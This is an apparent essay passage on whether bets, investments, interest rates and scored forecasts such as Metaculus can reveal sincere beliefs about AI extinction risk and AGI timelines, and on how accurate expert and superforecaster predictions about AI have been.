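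A bet on extinction differs from a loan if repayment depends on something besides survival. One commenter on Caplan's post had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky if the chance that such an AI exists, given that humanity survives, is below 1%. The bet is therefore some evidence of his beliefs, but it doesn't show whether he thinks the chance is low because such an AI would kill everyone or because nobody will ever build one.

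### Can the optimist expect to be paid?

Prepayment also exposes the optimist to counterparty risk, the chance that the loser doesn't pay. This risk is unusually high here because the more certain the pessimist is of extinction, the less reason they have to keep money for repayment. A pessimist who thought that spending everything might save humanity could even feel obliged to spend it all. Colbourn, who was willing to bet up to $250,000, found it hard to offer strangers a guarantee. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. An automated contract holding cryptocurrency would need collateral worth much more than the debt, in case the cryptocurrency's price fell.

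A guarantee would also defeat the purpose of the bet for the pessimist. To secure the bet with Grilo, Colbourn would have had to lock up at least €20,000 so that PauseAI could have €10,000. If he had that much to spare, he could have given PauseAI half of it. According to a commenter who had read their exchange, Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Colbourn's betting, that a pessimist who has to lock up the repayment gains nothing financially.

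Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his money for the long term anyway, since he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting another five years. He also expected his investments to more than double before he had to pay. The plan is coherent but depends on high returns if humanity survives, which an optimist could expect too. In the end, Grilo relied on Colbourn's reputation.

Even if everyone pays, optimists such as Caplan and Grilo will win every extinction bet that anyone lives to see settled, whether the danger was negligible or one in three. If pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Colbourn are right, nobody will be around to see it. The pessimist draws attention to the risk now but will look foolish later if humanity survives.

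### Should pessimists be in debt?

If a loan is as good as a bet, pessimists' borrowing may show what they believe. Caplan has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. The psychologist Paul Bloom had a similar suspicion about a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement, the professor dodged the question.

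How much a pessimist should borrow depends heavily on how likely they think extinction is. Someone with $100,000 to spend over two periods, with logarithmic utility and no interest, does best to spend $50,000 in each if there is no risk of extinction. If they think there is a 10% chance that the world will end between the two periods, they should spend about $52,600 in the first. At 50% they should spend about $66,700, and at 90% about $90,900. Even a very worried person should mostly plan for surviving, because the plan only matters if they survive. Caplan's challenge is therefore strong against Bloom's professor but very weak against someone who puts the risk at 10%.

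Some pessimists do live differently. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了,还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider article by Rob Price, describes AI researchers and other tech workers who have stopped saving for retirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has less money every year. A researcher who goes by Henry puts the chance that AI will threaten humanity's survival within a few years at about 50%. He gives a third of his income to AI safety groups and planned to build a shelter against engineered diseases for under $10,000. These are anecdotes, and they involve spending savings, not borrowing. Henry's donations also suggest that a sincere pessimist might not go on a spending spree if the money could help reduce the risk.

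Pessimists who want to influence policy also have to consider how their financial choices look to funders and officials. Saving for retirement may make them seem insincere, but remortgaging a house to pay for a last trip may make them seem like cranks, which probably does more damage.

### Puts, calls and Nvidia

Cowen, who had long regarded people's investments as their real bets, asked why pessimists weren't betting against the stock market. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he acknowledged the common answer that the end will come as a complete surprise. But he argued that if share prices won't fall at all beforehand, pessimists must expect neither events nor their own arguments to persuade any more investors. He took this as a sign that the arguments are weak.

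He made the challenge more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), where he argued that pessimists should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options, cheap contracts that pay off only if prices fall a long way. They could keep the rest of their money in shares. He thinks most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the options would pay out well before everyone died. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) adds that if the world ends without warning, a person who bought the options out of savings will not have consumed any less.

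The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Marginal Revolution quotes, thought that Cowen was missing the point. Chivers mainly expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. He also sees some chance that AI will kill everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reported that people worried about AI safety mostly advise him to buy. Buying Nvidia had paid off well for him, and some of these people recommend call options, which pay off if the market rises sharply. He argued that for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

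Cowen replies that owning shares is an easy bet, since someone who is completely wrong about AI can still expect a normal return. That is fair, and a profit on Nvidia shares is not evidence about extinction. But puts are no better as a test. They would pay out if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble, so they suit an investor who thinks AI is overrated at least as well as one who thinks it is deadly. And people who come to share the pessimists' view needn't sell their shares, because shares are valuable in exactly those worlds where AI makes companies rich and people survive. Share prices could therefore keep rising while the pessimists' arguments spread.

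Timing is also a problem. Someone who spends $10,000 a year on puts and sees no crash for ten years has lost $100,000 by then, even if the crash comes in the eleventh year. One writer who tried to design a hedge against an AI disaster 4 to 20 years away couldn't find a suitable product. A fund that gains when markets become more volatile had lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Cowen's advice makes the most sense for people who expect visible disasters soon, such as a series of major cyberattacks. He can reasonably ask those who aren't buying any protection why they aren't.

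### What interest rates say about everyone else

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned from individuals to the market as a whole. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases lenders demand more for parting with their money. A simple version of the standard model is

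*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% adds eight percentage points to the interest rate. An annual extinction risk of 5% adds another five.

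Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year debt were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason to expect an even stronger effect on interest rates. If people's share of the AI workforce will depend on their wealth when it arrives, they will compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year rates could reach 10–16%.

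The evidence so far gives pessimists little support. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher growth expectations tend to have higher long-term real rates, which suggests that rates respond to beliefs about the future. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields moved substantially around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, but fell on average. In the simple model, that means investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. A release can have this effect if it is less impressive than investors had expected.

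Yudkowsky rejected the inference from low rates. He agreed that someone who knew the world would end in 2030 needn't save for retirement, but denied that they could make money by trading on that knowledge. Traders profit from foresight when other people come to agree with them, and he doubted that most people would accept that they were about to die before it happened. By his reasoning, low rates show only that traders don't expect a widespread belief in imminent extinction. Others answered that a trader could still profit if rapid growth or smaller AI disasters came first, and that someone who takes out a long-term loan benefits from the money even if other traders never come to agree. But few people can get a large unsecured loan for 15 years, and pension fund managers who fear extinction in 2045 gain nothing personally by selling the fund's bonds.

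Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a different problem, which is that economic growth can take different forms. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods might not. If AI is about to produce a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a person's life, it would make sense to save for it, and extra saving pushes interest rates down.

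Low interest rates are reasonable evidence that few large investors expect either explosive growth or extinction soon. They are poor evidence about whether a particular pessimist is sincere, because that person has too little money to move the market. A rise in rates wouldn't by itself show whether investors were hoping for growth or fearing extinction.

### Betting on laws instead

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2026 that pessimists bet that governments will adopt policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres or a US-China agreement on advanced AI. If the policy happens, the pessimists get paid in a world where they expect to live long enough to enjoy the money. If it doesn't, they lose money that they expected to have less time to use.

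Unlike the prepaid bets, this one does depend on beliefs about extinction. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a moratorium passes, and a pessimist thinks the chance of that is 10%. They also think humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with a moratorium and a 40% chance without one. If they care only about money they will be alive to spend, the contract is worth

$100 × (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ $18

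Someone who agreed about the policy's chances of passing but wasn't worried about extinction would pay only $10. An onlooker who sees a person pay $18 can't tell whether that person fears AI or is unusually confident that Congress will pass the policy. If many pessimists bought these contracts, the price would also become a worse forecast of whether the policy will pass.

Commenters raised other difficulties. A pessimist who wants money to reduce the risk may need it most if a policy narrowly fails and hardly at all if it solves the problem, so it is hard to know which side to bet on. Betting $100 on a moratorium also offers $100 to anyone who bets against it and helps block it, and it ties up money that could have gone to the campaign. Several commenters doubted that any financial instrument would change the minds of people who use the betting challenge to dismiss AI risk.

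Another option is to bet on harm short of extinction. One commenter offered to bet that deaths caused by AI will exceed 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050. With a world population of eight billion, that is 80 deaths, so the optimist could lose the bet and still be right about extinction. A much higher threshold would be closer to the real dispute, but a pessimist who expects a sudden takeover could keep losing such bets until the takeover happened.

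## Can scored forecasts do the same job without money?

Public scoring can hurt careless forecasters' reputations even when they bet no money. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users state the probability of an event, or a range of likely dates, and can revise their forecast until the question closes. Once the question has an answer, the site scores each forecast and adds the result to the user's public record. It also awards medals for accuracy.

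### Points instead of dollars

The scoring formula has to make honesty pay, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how an obvious formula fails. Suppose users simply earned the probability they had given to whatever happened. Someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying so, but 0.80 by saying 5%. Metaculus uses the logarithm of that probability instead, and, as with the Brier score, forecasters get their best average by reporting what they believe. On a yes-or-no question, the site's Baseline score works out as

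100 × (1 + log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An answer of 50% earns nothing either way. The most extreme answer the site allows, 99.9%, earns almost 100 points if it is right and loses almost 900 if it is wrong.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 60% likely. By their own estimate, they will gain 2.9 points on average if they announce 60%, lose 4.9 if they announce 75%, and lose 42 if they announce 90%. Other people's beliefs don't change these figures, whereas a bettor can profit by overstating the probability to someone who thinks the event is even more likely than that.

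Scoring also avoids some problems that make bets hard to interpret. A forecaster doesn't need a willing opponent, whereas Marcus needed Musk to accept his bet, and Musk never did. A forecaster also states an exact probability, while Brundage's odds show only that he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. And because nobody pays in advance, a forecast about the end of the world can't serve as a loan, as a bet can.

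However, scoring penalises only people who choose to submit forecasts. A commentator with a large audience loses nothing by ignoring Metaculus. Prizes can also bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total score, so someone who doubles their score gets about four times as much. When there are only a few questions, this favours people who gamble on extreme answers. Metaculus says the method is essentially proper (meaning that honesty is the best strategy) only if the tournament has enough independent questions.

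Real-money markets give people a stronger reason to reveal what they know, but in AI the best-informed people are often insiders. Suppose an employee knows that their company will release a model this week, and a contract that pays $1 if the release happens costs 40 cents. The employee can turn $40 into $100, and their buying pushes the price up, which gives the public a better forecast. The outsiders who sold the contracts lose money, and they will trade less if they expect this to happen again. A manager who controls the release date could do more damage by betting against a release and then delaying it. An insider on Metaculus could use the same information, but would usually gain only points.

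### One AGI question, several arguments

Forecasters have been answering Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) since August 2020. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosts a copy with the full criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to identify it as an AI, and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must also score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first attempt. The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system or a developer credibly states that it has one. Otherwise, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote.

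In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. By early 2025 it was 4 April 2030, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. The median then slipped to 2033 by February 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the forecasters it follows also moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. In late 2026 the Metaculus median is 15 April 2030, almost the same date as in early 2025, but now less than three and a half years away instead of five. Some of the movement may come from newcomers, since the number of forecasters has grown from about 1,500 to 1,900 and the median doesn't show who changed their mind.

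Forecasters have very little at stake on this much-quoted date. The question closes in December 2199, and when a question resolves early, Metaculus counts the remaining time as zeros in each user's average. If AGI arrives in April 2030, forecasters can earn points for fewer than 10 of the question's 179 years, so even a perfect forecaster would get only about 5% of the normal score.

People also disagree about whether the criteria describe AGI. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, considers them too strict because robotics lags behind other abilities. An AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail to build the car. It might also fail the conversation test by refusing a judge's request that its developer forbids. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about the opposite concern, that a rigid system unable to develop new skills could pass. Its few traders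 put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%. Both complaints could be correct, because the four tests cover only a few abilities and one requires a physical skill that many definitions of AGI leave out.

A different definition gives dates about two decades later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. When the institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in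 forecasting tournaments). Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

### Who has been accurate?

The best evidence on how well such people forecast AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. They could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the chance each group had given to what happened on four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

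| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the IMO question, the experts did about as well as Christiano, who had said 8%. Yudkowsky, who had said 16%, did better than both. The experts beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits, the unit Christiano used.

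Across all 38 questions, the experts' lead did not hold, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both had expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The AI results are a reason to take the experts more seriously on AI, but the four outcomes all depended on better language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

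The 2026 panel also seems to have been too cautious, at least about the near future. METR, a research organisation, measures AI by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a skilled human. The median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

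Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same bias when he scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, concluded nearly the opposite, that public predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress. The samples probably explain the difference. Taylor collected notable predictions, and people who volunteer striking claims about the next year tend to expect a lot. Panel members have to answer every question, including those on which they have nothing striking to predict.

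Individuals can also keep their own score. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For 2025, she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks but had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She predicted an annual rate of about $17 billion, and the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. She expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error, and she raised her guess on the blog to more than 100 hours.

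Cotra had also named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She graded them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest IMO problem. Making a short video and making a simple game looked close or probably done, and she couldn't tell whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper. Cotra thought AI might well make a short film good enough for a festival by the end of the year, but that planning a wedding was far off.

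Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But if AI finishes the year with four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, the results will match her probabilities exactly. Grading her own forecasts also gave her a lot of discretion. AI had proved new theorems, and although several people doubted that it could write them up well enough to publish, she decided that it had beaten her prediction "in spirit". She could have ruled the other way and looked more accurate.

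Anyone can now cheaply get a forecast to compare with a pundit's claim. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how far that skill extends to less conventional ones.

### The best answer is always "no"

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of it. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by some date. If people survive to score the forecast, reporting 10% earns 85 points on Metaculus's Baseline formula, while reporting 0.1% earns 99.9. So a formula that rewards honesty on other questions gives this forecaster a reason to understate the risk. Optimists have the same advantage in a bet on extinction.

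It is unclear whether a forecaster's record on other questions can substitute for a bet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert in the persuasion tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. When the institute compared such estimates with accuracy on the resolved questions, the correlations were all close to zero. This was a weak test, because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on what would happen in the short run, so the results could hardly favour either side.

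Four months of paid argument didn't bring the two sides to agreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of an embarrassing result is remote. If so, Tabarrok's tax is most needed on questions where nobody could collect on a bet. Wording also affects the estimates. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in…") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording affected the experts and superforecasters less, since many of them had settled views or were used to probabilities.

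Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can settle. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate teams and paying each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and report honestly can best predict its answer by working out the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other.

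But there are other such points. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could do serious modelling and all say 500 million, or make no effort and all say zero. In either case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the modelling, the others have to do it too.

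That deals with laziness better than with shared error. Suppose every member of both teams privately puts the risk of extinction at 10% but expects everyone else to say 1%. Anyone who cares only about the prize will say 1%, both medians will be 1%, and everyone will receive the full prize. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

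Their main experiment doesn't remove this doubt. They asked 1,284 people to forecast things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win a bonus for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third group's. But the superforecasters were competing for an accuracy prize, so the people trying to match them had a target tied to real outcomes. Two teams predicting each other's views on extinction would have no such target.

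The researchers' second study is closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, they used reciprocal scoring with two teams of accurate forecasters, who estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was almost 379,000. A forecaster who predicted the true figure would have earned a smaller bonus on that question than one whose forecast was close to the teams' median.

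The persuasion tournament has the same ambiguity. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk, and strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were. This could mean that the worried participants had poorer judgement. But if people assume that others think much as they do, unworried participants will better predict a mostly unworried group, whether or not the danger is real.
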